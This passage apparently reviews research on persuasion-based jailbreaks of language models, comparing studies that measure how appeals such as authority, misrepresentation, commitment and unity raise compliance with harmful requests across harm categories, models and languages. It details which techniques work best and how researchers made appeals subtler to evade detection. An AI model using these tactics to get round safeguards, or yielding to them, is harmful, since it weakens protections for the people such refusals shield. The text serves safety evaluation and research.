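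OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the requests and judged the answers, and its GPT-3.5 was the target. Zeng and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.792 between GPT-4 and human raters to support using it as the judge, but that figure comes from an earlier study and doesn't cover answers to persuasive prompts. Some of the answers they print as successes are quite general. The one for fraud describes how advance-fee scammers contact people and win their trust, much as a consumer guide might. The one for hate speech contains offensive jokes. A general explanation could therefore earn the top score for fraud, while for hate speech the model had to produce the harmful text itself. The researchers leave open whether the answers would do real harm, since much of the information is available online.

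They also set out to check whether the rewrites asked the same question as the originals, but give no figure for how many did.

The use of a single target model matters because different appeals work on different models. For each of six models, Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and colleagues ranked Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion by how informative the resulting harmful answers were. Authority came first on Gemma 3 and Phi-4 and last on Llama 3. Scarcity came first on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3, but sixth on Phi-4. If the best technique varies by model, and its effect varies by category, the order of the categories may well vary by model too.

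### Repeating the scan on other models

The experiment is difficult to repeat exactly. CHATS-lab, the research group that hosts the project's website, withheld the model that rewrote the requests, so later researchers have had to make their own rewrites. The group also warns that the prompts may no longer work because the researchers told Meta and OpenAI about them before publication.

Ke, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Prompting with Persuasion Skills in Jailbreaking Large Language Models*, applied five of the techniques to 50 AdvBench requests and refined the prompts over four rounds, testing them on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Vicuna and ChatGLM. The success rate reached 100% for phishing, which fits the earlier result for fraud. It was zero for hate crime but above 80% for hate speech and racism, which conflicts with the idea that models generally resist hateful requests.

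These figures support few firm conclusions because the 50 requests fall into 30 categories, fewer than two per category on average, and keyword matching determined what counted as success. The rewriting model also repeatedly failed to produce an effective prompt for a hateful political speech. Such failures lower a category's measured success rate even if the target model would have complied with a better prompt.

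In the closest repetition, which is much larger, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (*IndicSafeEval*, 2026) tested six of the techniques on ten categories with 30 requests each. They wrote the prompts in English, translated them into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi, and sent them to five open models. Each request had one rewrite per technique. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as success, which is a looser rule than the original scan used.

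Mondal and colleagues also sent plain requests to three of the models: Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Averaging the English results for those three gives a baseline and a lift for each category:

| Category | Plain request | With persuasion, average of six techniques | Lift in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illegal activity | 7.8% | 83.5% | 75.7 |
| Physical harm | 11.1% | 82.0% | 70.9 |
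| Malware | 14.4% | 77.0% | 62.6 |
| Fraud | 8.9% | 69.3% | 60.4 |
| Privacy violation | 14.4% | 72.2% | 57.8 |
| Government decisions | 38.9% | 84.8% | 45.9 |
| Hate speech | 12.2% | 51.9% | 39.6 |
| Economic harm | 57.8% | 79.3% | 21.5 |
| Financial advice | 83.3% | 82.0% | −1.3 |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 86.5% | −10.2 |

Political lobbying has the highest success rate when requests are rewritten persuasively, and Mondal and colleagues count it among the most vulnerable categories. But the three models complied even more often with the plain requests, so persuasion can't be the reason for the high rate. Compliance may have dropped with persuasion because some rewrites asked for something other than the campaign material in the original request.

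Hate speech has the lowest success rate with persuasion on all three models, as the original scan would suggest. Persuasion raised compliance more for hate speech than for economic harm, but economic harm had much less room to rise. As a share of the possible gain, the increase for hate speech was 45%, the smallest among the eight categories in which compliance rose, compared with 82% for illegal activity.

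Fraud ranked first in the original scan, but here only hate speech has a lower success rate. Persuasion still raised compliance with fraud requests by 60 points, the fourth-largest increase among the ten categories. The increase is the fairer comparison because the original baselines were all close to zero. The two studies used different requests, techniques and scoring rules, so fraud's lower rank doesn't necessarily mean that newer models have become better at refusing it.

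*Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) used contrasting questions instead of persuasive appeals, and its results put the harm categories in yet another order. Average success rates were 71.64% for fraud and deception, 66.00% for hate, harassment and violence, and 21.48% for physical harm.

### The interaction in the newer data

The interaction between technique and category is easier to see with more requests. On Llama 3.1 8B in English, logical appeal worked on 2 of the 30 malware requests, fewer than the 3 that worked without any appeal. Misrepresentation, in which the user lies about who they are or what they want, worked on 28. Of the ten categories, malware was the most resistant to logical appeal and the least resistant to misrepresentation. On malware requests, Gemma and Qwen also complied more with misrepresentation than with logical appeal, but only by 10 to 13 percentage points.

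Even for hate speech, models' resistance depends on the persuasion technique. When Mondal and colleagues tested expert endorsement separately in the four Indian languages, it worked on Qwen for 51% of the hate speech prompts, the third-highest rate of the ten categories.

The original contrast between law and politics remains untested. Mondal and colleagues have no category for legal advice, and their political requests succeeded so often without persuasion that adding it could not have raised the success rate much.

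Language can matter as much as technique. With Gemma, persuasion raised compliance with the fraud requests by 66 percentage points in English but lowered it by 20 in Punjabi, where the model had already complied with 73% of the plain requests. Mondal and colleagues caution that low success in Punjabi and Marathi may reflect weak command of those languages, because a confused answer is less likely to count as harmful.

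In samples of 100 answers per language, the judge marked an average of 73% as successful jailbreaks, while human annotators marked 67%. The judge's instructions also seem to contain the reworded message instead of the original request, so it could count a full answer to a milder question as a success.

Some of the figures look faulty. For financial advice on Llama, seven combinations of a persuasion technique with Bengali or Hindi have a success rate of exactly zero, although the model complied with 60% of the plain requests in Bengali and 77% in Hindi. Missing or unscored answers seem a more likely explanation than the model refusing every request. Mondal and colleagues report financial advice as Llama's most resistant category, but it probably would not be without those zeros.

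The study also provides little evidence about how the categories compare on larger models, because Mondal and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini only on physical harm. In that category, persuasive prompts in the four Indian languages succeeded 46.8% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B and 46.1% on GPT-4o-mini.

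## Benchmarks that reword the same requests in every category

Benchmarks that reword requests reduce two weaknesses of the 14-category scan, which used few requests and had no controls. Researchers write the same number of requests for every category, then reword each request in the same ways. Some rewordings add a persuasive appeal, while others change only the spelling, style or language. The second kind serves as a control, since it gives an idea of how much rewording affects compliance without persuasion.

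Xie and colleagues built SORRY-Bench this way in 2024. They phrased all 440 plain requests as instructions, so that grammar would not differ between topics, and then made 20 reworded sets:

- six writing styles: questions, slang, uncommon dialects, technical terms, role-play and misspellings
- five persuasion techniques from the list of 40: logical appeal, authority endorsement, misrepresentation, evidence-based persuasion and expert endorsement
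- four encodings and ciphers, such as Morse code
- five languages: Malayalam, Tamil, Marathi, Chinese and French

GPT-4 wrote the versions in the first two groups after seeing a few examples of each. Every request has one version per rewording, which adds 8,800 prompts to the original 440. Each of the 44 topics therefore has 50 persuasive prompts.

### Compliance before any persuasion

Xie and colleagues sent the plain requests to 56 models. On average, the models complied with 9% to 11% of the requests about harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes. They complied with 74% to 80% of the requests for legal advice and for texts promoting a religion or an ethical belief. Average compliance was below 50% for 36 of the 44 topics.

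Individual models differed widely from these averages. Zephyr 7B Beta and an early version of Mistral 7B complied with every request even in the three topics that models refused most. Gemini 1.5 Flash refused all the requests for legal advice, which most other models granted. At least one model refused all ten requests in 41 of the topics, and only two of the 440 requests got an answer from every model.

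Baselines also changed between versions of the same product. GPT-3.5 complied with 27% of the requests in its June 2023 version, 11% in November and 16% the following January. A category's baseline therefore applies only to the model version it was measured on, and a lift calculated from an older version's baseline could be badly wrong.

For most topics, models that complied more often than others in one topic also did so in the rest. Medical and legal advice were exceptions. Across the 56 models, compliance in either had a correlation below 0.5 with compliance in any other topic, so a model's strictness about crime is a weak predictor of whether it will draft a contract.

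### What persuasion adds

Xie and colleagues tested the reworded requests on only eight models because of the computing required. The table gives each model's compliance rate for plain requests and the change in percentage points under different rewordings.

| Model | Plain request | Five persuasion techniques | Slang | Misspellings | Question form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 30% | +52 to +65 | +12 | +5 | +2 |
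| GPT-3.5 | 16% | +37 to +64 | +3 | 0 | −1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +23 to +38 | +5 | +8 | +2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | +27 to +45 | +9 | +1 | −1 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | +49 to +67 | −4 | +12 | −1 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | +22 to +42 | −4 | −2 | −8 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | +5 to +22 | −11 | +2 | −13 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | 0 to +23 | 0 | +1 | −11 |

On the first six models, even the weakest persuasion technique raised compliance more than slang, misspellings or question form did. Some of the small differences may be noise, because compliance rates changed by 1 to 5 points when Xie and colleagues switched off the randomness in six models' answers without changing the requests.

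Persuasive rewrites often turn a demand into a question. That change alone never raised compliance by more than 2 points, and it lowered compliance on six of the eight models, so the polite grammar of a persuasive request probably explains little of its success. But a rewrite can also soften what the user asks for. None of the writing styles can be used to test for that, and Xie and colleagues describe no check that the persuasive versions still asked for the same thing.

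On some models, other rewordings worked about as well as persuasion or better. Role-play raised compliance by 30 points on Mistral and 28 on OpenChat, more than any of the five persuasion techniques. On Gemma, translating requests into Malayalam, Tamil or Marathi raised it by 55 to 60 points, about as much as persuasion did.

Mistral's lifts are small mostly because its compliance was already high. Misrepresentation raised its compliance from 67% to 89%, two thirds of the possible gain. Llama 3 8B had a larger lift, from 22% to 51%, but this was only 37% of its possible gain. The same technique achieved 93% of the possible gain on GPT-4o.

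### What the averages reveal about categories

Neither the paper nor its appendices break down the persuasion results by topic. Xie and colleagues report compliance on each topic for plain requests, but for each rewording they report only an average across all topics. For most models, these averages are not enough to tell whether persuasion works equally well across topics. Llama 3 8B complied with 51% of requests reworded with misrepresentation, which could mean about half the requests in every topic, or nearly all of them in half the topics and almost none in the others.

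GPT-4o is a partial exception because so few refusals remained. At 95% compliance, it refused about 22 of the 440 requests worded with misrepresentation, and at most 26 after allowing for rounding. Each topic has ten requests, so it could have refused every request in at most two topics. Its lifts must also have varied widely, because it refused all ten plain requests for sexually explicit writing, which left room for a lift of 100 points, but already granted most of those for advice on adult content, which left little room. The averages do not show which topics the remaining refusals were in, so they cannot identify the most resistant topics.

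Some of the apparent compliance may also come from errors by the judge. In one example from Xie and colleagues, the model received a plain request for a website presenting eating disorders as healthy. It designed a site about exercise and balanced meals, but the judge counted the answer as compliance. Such mistakes seem more likely in topics where a harmful request closely resembles a harmless one.

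Another team could calculate the missing results, since Xie and colleagues have released the requests and the judge. But the 50 persuasive prompts in each topic come from only ten requests. If outcomes for the same request have a correlation of 0.3, the 50 prompts provide about as much information as 23 independent ones, too few to rank 44 topics reliably. Results for the four broad domains would be more reliable because they cover more requests, with 50 each for hate speech and advice, 150 for inappropriate topics and 190 for crimes and torts.

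### The 2026 rerun

In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark on Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba. Their main aim was to teach a model to refuse supportively, using methods from crisis counselling. They left out the question form and removed 37 requests that also appeared in their training data, which left 403 requests and 19 rewordings.

Without a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer gives the model), Qwen complied with 17.1% of the plain requests and an average of 25.4% of the reworded ones. Persuasion was the most effective group of rewordings:

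| Rewording | Compliance rate | Change from plain request, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logical appeal | 59.3% | +42.2 |
| Misrepresentation | 49.4% | +32.3 |
| Evidence-based persuasion | 45.2% | +28.1 |
| Authority endorsement | 41.4% | +24.3 |
| Expert endorsement | 30.8% | +13.7 |
| Slang | 21.8% | +4.7 |
| Role-play | 16.1% | −1.0 |

The overall average of 25.4% understates the effect of persuasion. The five persuasive rewordings average 45.2%, so the other 14 average about 18.3%, barely above the plain rate. Ciphers lower the average for those 14 because Qwen often could not decode the requests, while Tamil (34.7%) and Malayalam (29.5%) raise it.

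The results for a second model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, were very similar, with 59.6% compliance for logical appeal and 50.9% for misrepresentation. Persuasion therefore still worked on models released about two years after those in the original test, though less well than on GPT-4o. Evidence-based persuasion, which had been the weakest of the five techniques or tied for weakest on all eight older models, came third on Qwen3.5-27B.

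A system prompt can lower compliance with plain requests without lowering average compliance with reworded ones. When Barmina and colleagues told Qwen3.5-27B only that it was a helpful assistant, compliance with plain requests fell from 17.1% to 13.2%, but the average for reworded requests stayed at 25.4%. The average lift from rewording therefore grew from 8.3 to 12.2 points, although average compliance did not rise for any group of prompts. The longer prompt with counselling methods lowered the average for reworded requests to 19.0% and reduced compliance with logical appeals from 59.3% to 46.2%.

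Further training had a much larger effect. After training on supportive refusals in five areas (suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence), the model complied with none of the 403 plain requests and almost none of the reworded ones. If that is correct, it must also have refused harmless requests on topics outside its training, such as legal advice. Yet on XSTest, a separate test with pairs of safe and unsafe questions, it refused only 17% of the unsafe questions, down from 59% before training. Barmina and colleagues conclude that its refusals generalise poorly beyond the five areas, which is hard to reconcile with total refusal across 44 topics.

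Results by risk category might have explained the discrepancy. The main text refers readers to an appendix for these results, but the appendix breaks results down only by type of rewording, so the category results missing from Xie and colleagues' work are missing from the rerun too.

### One appeal across 314 categories

*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested a single persuasion technique on far more categories. Its lead author, Yi Zeng, had also led the study of 40 techniques. The researchers took 314 narrow categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, and wrote five to ten requests for each. GPT-4o then reworded every request in an uncommon dialect and with an authority endorsement, and people reviewed the results. The benchmark has 5,694 prompts.

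Its judge received different instructions for each category, which should make comparisons between categories fairer. The judge agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.86, compared with 0.69 in earlier work that used one set of instructions for every category.

The 22 models tested had average refusal rates ranging from 15% for DBRX Instruct to 89% for Claude 3 Sonnet. Models refused requests for hate speech most consistently. They were least likely to refuse requests for advice in regulated industries, automated decisions about people (such as whether to approve a loan) and political persuasion.

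Refusal rates differ between narrow categories that a broader heading would combine. Every model refused most requests for hate speech about age, but many often complied when the target was gender, occupation or genetic information. Within self-harm, models generally refused requests about cutting less often than requests about suicide or eating disorders. Two benchmarks could therefore report different refusal rates for "self-harm" simply because they include different proportions of these subjects.

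The main results combine the plain, dialect and authority versions, so they cannot show what the appeal to authority added. A combined refusal rate of 60% in a category could mean that models refused 60% of each version, or that they refused 80% of the plain and dialect versions and 20% of the authority versions. With about six requests per category, separate figures for the 314 narrow categories would be very uncertain, but Zeng, Yang and colleagues also group these into 45 broader categories, for which separate figures would be much more informative.

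### Tone of voice

In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) took 512 harmful requests from three existing collections, reworded them in 11 tones, including fearful, flattering, compassionate and threatening, and tested them on 16 models. Some of these tones come close to emotional appeals, although the rewrites often add only a few words of feeling and no argument. The researchers made one set of prompts by putting each request into a fixed template for each tone, and another by having GPT-4.1 rewrite the whole request.

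The largest reported rise was on Llama 3.2 3B, where the success rate for 200 HarmBench requests rose from 7.0% to 64.5% with GPT-4.1's rewrites. But these figures seem to count a request as a success if any of the 11 tones worked. Averaged over the 16 models, the HarmBench success rate was about 10% in plain form, 20% with templates and 36% with rewrites. The most effective single tone, curiosity, reached only 13.8%. If that figure is comparable with the others, much of the rise comes from the extra attempts.

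Fearful and compassionate tones came next, at 13.2% and 12.2%. The threatening, scolding and passive-aggressive tones stayed below 3%, which fits the earlier finding that threats persuade models poorly.

Panda and Rai also had GPT-4.1 rewrite the emotional prompts in neutral language before the target model saw them. On Llama 3.3 70B, this cut the attack success rate on HarmBench from 63.0% to 14.0%, close to the 10.5% for plain requests. They take this as evidence that the emotional tone had raised the success rate. But on JailbreakHub, another collection of requests, the same model complied with 59.6% of the plain requests and only 14.6% of the neutralised ones, so the neutral rewriting probably changed more than the tone.

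The study reports results by model, tone and collection, but not by harm category. In a check of 400 answers, its judge, GPT-4.1, missed unethical answers in 6% of cases, typically ones with misinformation or subtle persuasion. A breakdown by category using this judge would therefore probably understate compliance with requests for misinformation.

### Where the category orders agree and clash

HarmBench has 510 requests sorted into seven categories, including cybercrime, misinformation, and harassment and bullying. Researchers have also rewritten its requests to be persuasive, which provides the kind of material needed to compare categories. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) describes one set of 1,000 prompts, made by applying five techniques to each of 200 requests.

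*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports results by HarmBench category for prompt templates in many languages, and *X-Teaming* (2025) does so for attacks spread over several messages. Neither attack relied on a fixed set of persuasion techniques. The table lists these results alongside those from the other benchmarks. The figures for Mondal and colleagues are averages over five models and four Indian languages.

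| Source | Prompts | Highest compliance | Lowest compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xie and colleagues | Plain requests | Legal advice; promoting religion or ethical beliefs | Harassment; child-related crimes; sexual crimes |
| Zeng, Yang and colleagues | Plain, dialect and authority versions combined | Advice in regulated industries; automated decisions; political persuasion | Hate speech |
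| Mondal and colleagues | Six persuasion techniques | Government decisions; illegal activity | Hate speech; fraud |
| *How I Aligned Your Model* | Multilingual templates | Misinformation; cybercrime | Harassment and bullying |
| *X-Teaming* | Attacks over several messages | Cybercrime | Misinformation; general harm |

Hateful or harassing content ranks at or near the bottom in four of the five rows. This agreement is partly just in the category names, because Xie and colleagues use "harassment" for behaviour such as secretly recording people, and put insults and threats under hate speech. Mondal and colleagues found that hate speech had the lowest success rate in each of the four Indian languages, averaging 46%, with fraud next lowest at 58%. The order at the top of their ranking is much less clear, because government decisions, illegal activity, political lobbying and physical harm all lie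 between 72% and 74%.

The results disagree most on misinformation. It was one of the two categories most vulnerable to the multilingual templates, but among the more resistant in *X-Teaming*. The templates succeeded at most 17% of the time in the largest group of requests, whereas *X-Teaming* reports success rates of 89% or more for misinformation on six of eight models. Its percentages are consistent with a category of 27 requests, so the apparent resistance of most of those models reflects only two or three refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted more clearly, with the attack succeeding 48% of the time.

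All five rankings sort categories by compliance, not by how much persuasion increased it, and only Mondal and colleagues compare persuasive with plain requests in each category. In the Indian languages, persuasion raised compliance by an average of 39.1 points on Qwen3 8B and 31.6 on Gemma 3 4B, with the largest gains for illegal activity, malware and physical harm. The average gain on Llama 3.1 8B was only 11.0 points because it already complied with many of the plain requests in those languages.

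## Experiments with matched control prompts

A matched control prompt keeps the length, tone and context of a persuasive prompt and leaves out only the appeal. If a model complies more often with the persuasive prompt than with the control, the appeal is the likely cause. The slang and question-form versions in SORRY-Bench can't show how much of persuasion's effect comes from a longer, friendlier message.

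The request also stays the same word for word, so a rewriting model cannot soften it. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) illustrates how much softening can matter. Jordan took 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused to provide operational content, such as instructions or code, and asked instead for an explanation of the same topic. In 263 of the cases, the model then answered on all four attempts. None of the requests came from the openly harmful part of the benchmarks, where softening might have less effect.

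### An insult and a drug

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School have run two large experiments with matched controls. Robert Cialdini, whose seven principles they tested, is a co-author of both. For the first, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, gave GPT-4o mini two requests. One was to insult the user, and the other was to explain how to make lidocaine, a common local anaesthetic that the paper calls a restricted drug. They wrote a persuasive prompt and a matched control for each request and principle, and ran every prompt 1,000 times:

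2 requests × 7 principles × 2 versions × 1,000 conversations = 28,000

In the authority version of the insult request, the user says that Andrew Ng, a well-known AI developer, promised that the model would help. In the control, the promise comes from Jim Smith, who knows nothing about AI. GPT-4o mini insulted the user 72% of the time with Ng's name and 32% of the time with Smith's.

Over the whole experiment, compliance rose from 33.3% with the controls to 72.0% with persuasion:

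| Principle | Insult: control | Insult: persuasion | Lift in points | Drug: control | Drug: persuasion | Lift in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | 31.9% | 72.4% | 40.5 | 4.7% | 95.2% | 90.5 |
| Commitment | 18.8% | 100.0% | 81.2 | 0.7% | 100.0% | 99.3 |
| Liking | 28.3% | 49.6% | 21.3 | 99.9% | 99.6% | −0.3 |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% | 22.5% | 10.3 | 85.4% | 92.3% | 6.9 |
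| Scarcity | 13.2% | 85.1% | 71.9 | 47.9% | 77.0% | 29.1 |
| Social proof | 90.4% | 95.8% | 5.4 | 1.0% | 17.5% | 16.5 |
| Unity | 2.1% | 46.5% | 44.4 | 29.6% | 54.2% | 24.6 |
| All seven | 28.1% | 67.4% | 39.3 | 38.5% | 76.5% | 38.0 |

For a typical principle, the lifts for the insult and the drug are 24 points apart. These differences happen to cancel out in the bottom row, where the average lifts differ by about one point, so the similar averages aren't evidence that persuasion works evenly. Without authority, the average lift would be 39 points for the insult and 29 for the drug. Without scarcity, it would be 34 for the insult and 40 for the drug.

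Matched controls matter because extra wording can raise compliance even when it contains no intended appeal. The control for commitment is the plain request, which GPT-4o mini granted 18.8% of the time for the insult and 0.7% for the drug. Compliance across the drug controls averaged 38.5%, so the extra wording added 38 points, as much as the appeals then added. For the insult, it added only 9 points. In the control for liking, the user praises human beings before asking about the drug, and the model complied 99.9% of the time, which left almost no room for flattery to raise compliance. A study that compared persuasive prompts with plain requests would have found a rise of 76 points for the drug and 49 for the insult, and might have concluded that drug requests are much easier to argue for.

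Meincke and colleagues then added three other insults and two other medicines. Across 70,000 further conversations the lift was smaller, at 28 points, but again almost the same for both kinds of request: 28.6 for insults and 27.6 for drugs. The baselines were far apart, at about 13% for insults and 58% for drugs, so persuasion achieved 33% of the possible gain for insults and 65% for drugs. (The published regression only adds up if four fifths of these conversations concerned insults, so it may not cover exactly the requests that the text lists.)

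The effect was no longer even across the two kinds of request in a pilot on GPT-4o, a larger model from the same company, although the requests and the seven principles were of the same kinds as before. Of 49 combinations of request and principle, the model always complied with the control prompt in 12, and in another 10 it never complied, with or without persuasion. In the other 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. Nearly all of that rise came from insult requests, where compliance went from about 1% to 16%, while for drug requests it went from 67% to 69%. The rise for insult requests was also larger as a share of the possible gain, at 15% against 5%.

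These figures are limited evidence about harm. The model judge assessed only whether the model had done what the user asked, and nobody checked whether the chemistry was right. The printed sample answers give conflicting basic steps, so some would presumably fail. Both requests are also mild, since the user asks to be insulted and lidocaine is an ingredient in ordinary numbing creams.

### Six regulated substances and three reasoning models

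The second experiment dropped the insult and asked only about more tightly regulated substances. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, published in PNAS in May. All three models had reasoning switched on, so they worked through the request in text before answering. Jordan describes the study as preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plan before collecting data.

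They chose the substances systematically, starting from the United States' lists of controlled drugs and regulated chemicals. They grouped the candidates by pharmacological type, measured in a pilot how often models helped with each one, and kept those that models neither always refused nor always explained. From these they drew one substance per type: an anabolic steroid, an opioid, a stimulant, a barbiturate, a benzodiazepine and a precursor, which is a chemical used to make other drugs. The number of conversations was

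3 models × 6 substances × 7 principles × 2 versions × 500 = 126,000

Newer models often hedge, so the judge rated each answer on three levels. An answer that named chemicals but withheld details such as quantities or temperatures counted as partial compliance, and one with a substantive procedure and specific figures counted as full compliance. The headline rates combine the two, according to *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), a news report that includes an interview with the researchers. The rates therefore measure how often a model gave at least some help. If persuasion mostly turned refusals into partial answers, the added danger would be smaller than the rates suggest.

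Human raters scored a sample of 70 conversations, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at about 0.73. This is reasonable agreement on which answers helped more, but the judge could still be stricter or more lenient than the raters. The sample also averaged only about 12 conversations per substance, too few to show whether the judge was equally accurate on all six.

Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The rates for each principle cover 18,000 conversations:

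| Principle | Control | Persuasion | Lift in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |

The lift was positive in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and statistically significant in 19. With so many conversations, chance can't explain the overall result for these prompts. Each principle had only one pair of prompts, though, so the study is much weaker evidence of how other wordings of the same principle would do.

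Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of the principles, because the effects depended heavily on how they worded each one. After their first experiment, they also noted that other wordings and other models gave different results. Authority had a lift of about 65 points in that experiment, averaged over the two requests, but only 10 in the second, where they worded it quite differently. Scarcity's lift fell from about 50 points to 9. Commitment had the largest lift in both experiments, but its treatment also differs most from its control.

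The control for commitment is again the plain request, which the three models granted 47% of the time. The persuasive prompts using authority, liking, reciprocity and unity all had lower compliance rates than that. They raised compliance only relative to their matched controls, whose extra wording had lowered it. Averaged over all seven principles, compliance with the persuasive prompts was 16 points higher than with the matched controls but only about 4 points higher than with the plain request.

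The experiment is good evidence that an appeal can cause a model to comply, but weaker evidence that persuasion in general works much better than asking directly. Because the result is an average over three models and six substances, there could still be cases in which a model nearly always refuses the plain request but refuses less often when an appeal is added.

### Whether reasoning helps

All three models showed the effect with reasoning switched on, so reasoning doesn't make a model immune to it. The experiment didn't test the same models with reasoning switched off, so it can't show whether reasoning weakens the effect.

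Meincke and colleagues attribute the drop in lift from roughly 40 points to 16 partly to the newer models' reasoning and partly to the first experiment's easier request, the insult. The second explanation doesn't fit their data, because the lift in the first experiment was almost the same for lidocaine as for the insult. The two experiments also used different prompts, substances and scoring, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The newer models are probably harder to persuade, as the university's magazine Knowledge at Wharton reports, but better safety training could equally be the reason.

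There is some direct evidence that the models detect the persuasion tactics. In the liking condition, one model wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to "butter me up". The researchers told Dolan that compliance falls sharply when a newer model detects a tactic, so they made the appeals subtler, for example by placing a deadline in a long list of dull technical details.

The 16-point lift therefore comes from appeals the researchers had adapted to these models. A clumsier appeal might have had no effect or made the models more likely to refuse. The benchmarks in which one model rewrites hundreds of requests at once do not include this adjustment, which may be one reason results for the same named technique differ so much between studies.

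All three models are also the smaller, cheaper members of their families, and larger models may respond differently. The technique in Jordan's study raised compliance by 36.5 points on Claude Opus 5 but lowered it by 16 points on Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Differences between the six substances

The substances all belong to one harm category, but Meincke and colleagues report that baseline compliance varied widely among them. Models helped most readily with methylamine, the precursor, and least readily with thebaine, the opioid, and pemoline, the stimulant. Persuasion raised compliance whether the baseline was high or low.

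Persuasive appeals can raise compliance for every substance without raising it equally. Knowledge at Wharton reports that an appeal to unity raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with the request about the steroid from 6% to 66%. The average increase for unity across the 18 combinations of model and substance was 22 points, so the other 17 combinations must average about 20. Part of the gap may reflect the model rather than the substance, but the same appeal still had very different effects on requests that most benchmarks would put in the same category. A benchmark that used only the steroid to represent drugs would make Haiku look extremely easy to persuade with an appeal to unity.

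The researchers' choice of substances also affects the size of the lift. Requests that a model always refuses or always grants show no lift. Leaving them out makes the experiment more sensitive, because compliance with every remaining request can rise or fall, but it also makes the average lift larger than it would be for a random sample of regulated substances.

The GPT-4o pilot gives an idea of how much larger the lift is when only combinations with room to rise are counted. It was about 10 points in those 27 combinations and could have been at most 6 over all 49, because the other 22 could not contribute a rise. The pilot tested insults and common medicines, so the share of requests with no room to rise may be quite different for controlled drugs.

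Requests in the middle band may also be rare. Jordan collected prompts that models had refused from ten public benchmarks, left out the openly harmful ones, and sent each of the others four more times. Depending on the model, only 1.9% to 15.0% of them got a refusal on some attempts and a different response on others. The rest were mostly stable, as far as four attempts can show. If some harm categories have more requests in this band than others, persuasion could raise compliance much more in those categories even if it had the same effect on every borderline request. An experiment that samples only borderline requests can't detect that difference.

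The main study establishes that persuasion has a causal effect on compliance with borderline requests about regulated substances, which the experiments without matched controls could only suggest. It doesn't show whether persuasion works equally well across violence, fraud, misinformation and self-harm, because it includes none of those categories.

### How well the controls match

Some of the controls in the first experiment contain a cue against complying. In the social proof prompt, the user says that 92% of language models complied with such requests in a study. In the control, the figure is 8%, which implies that most models refuse. In the authority control, the user says that the person vouching for the request knows nothing about AI. The lift in these pairs is therefore the difference between a favourable cue and an unfavourable one. It might have been smaller if the controls had mentioned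 no figure or no third person.

Many pairs in the second experiment are more closely matched. For authority, both versions describe the same scene with a famous scientist and a stranger, and only the person who asks is different. For unity, a stranger becomes a relative. Length, setting and request are practically identical in these pairs, so the matched control works well.

But the scene makes the model play a character, and the relative belongs to that character. Haiku's 60-point rise may have occurred because the model was writing a character who helps family members more readily than strangers. Both versions involve role-play, so role-play alone can't explain the difference, but the appeal might have a much smaller effect when a user addresses the model as itself.

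The commitment pair is the least well matched. In the persuasive version, the model first answers a related but easier request, and the user then makes the real one. The control has no earlier exchange, so it differs in length and number of turns, and it lacks a complete answer of the kind the user wants next. The 36-point increase may come from the model staying consistent with an earlier commitment, as the principle says, or from it continuing the pattern of its previous answer. A control with an earlier exchange about something unrelated would help separate these explanations.

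It is hard to predict which way such a control would shift the result. In the first experiment, the control for scarcity opens with an exchange in which the model agrees to help with an unnamed task. GPT-4o mini then complied with the drug request 47.9% of the time, up from 0.7% for the plain request, but with the insult request 13.2% of the time, down from 18.8%.

Jordan's experiment shows that the choice of control can reverse a conclusion. Jordan tested the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, accepts a refusal, and then asks for something smaller. Both requests were for a negative opinion about an institution. The large one was for a full ranking, presented as objective fact, and the small one was for a single name. Jordan compared the technique with asking directly and with asking after the model had answered a harmless question on the same topic. The table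 gives compliance with the small request for the three models that Meincke and colleagues also tested.

| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After refusing the large request | Change from asking directly | Change from harmless question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 | +13.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | +5.2 | +39.7 |
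| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −2.2 | +8.3 |

The technique increases compliance on all three models when compared with the harmless question, which is the better match for length and context. Compared with asking directly, it reduces compliance on Haiku and makes no significant difference on the other two. Both comparisons are valid, since the first isolates the effect of the refusal and retreat within an ongoing conversation, and the second shows whether a user gains anything by using the technique instead of just asking. Jordan prefers the second, and also included a third control, in which the model first refused a large request on an unrelated topic. All nine models in the study complied more after refusing the related request than after refusing the unrelated one, though the difference was not significant on two of them.

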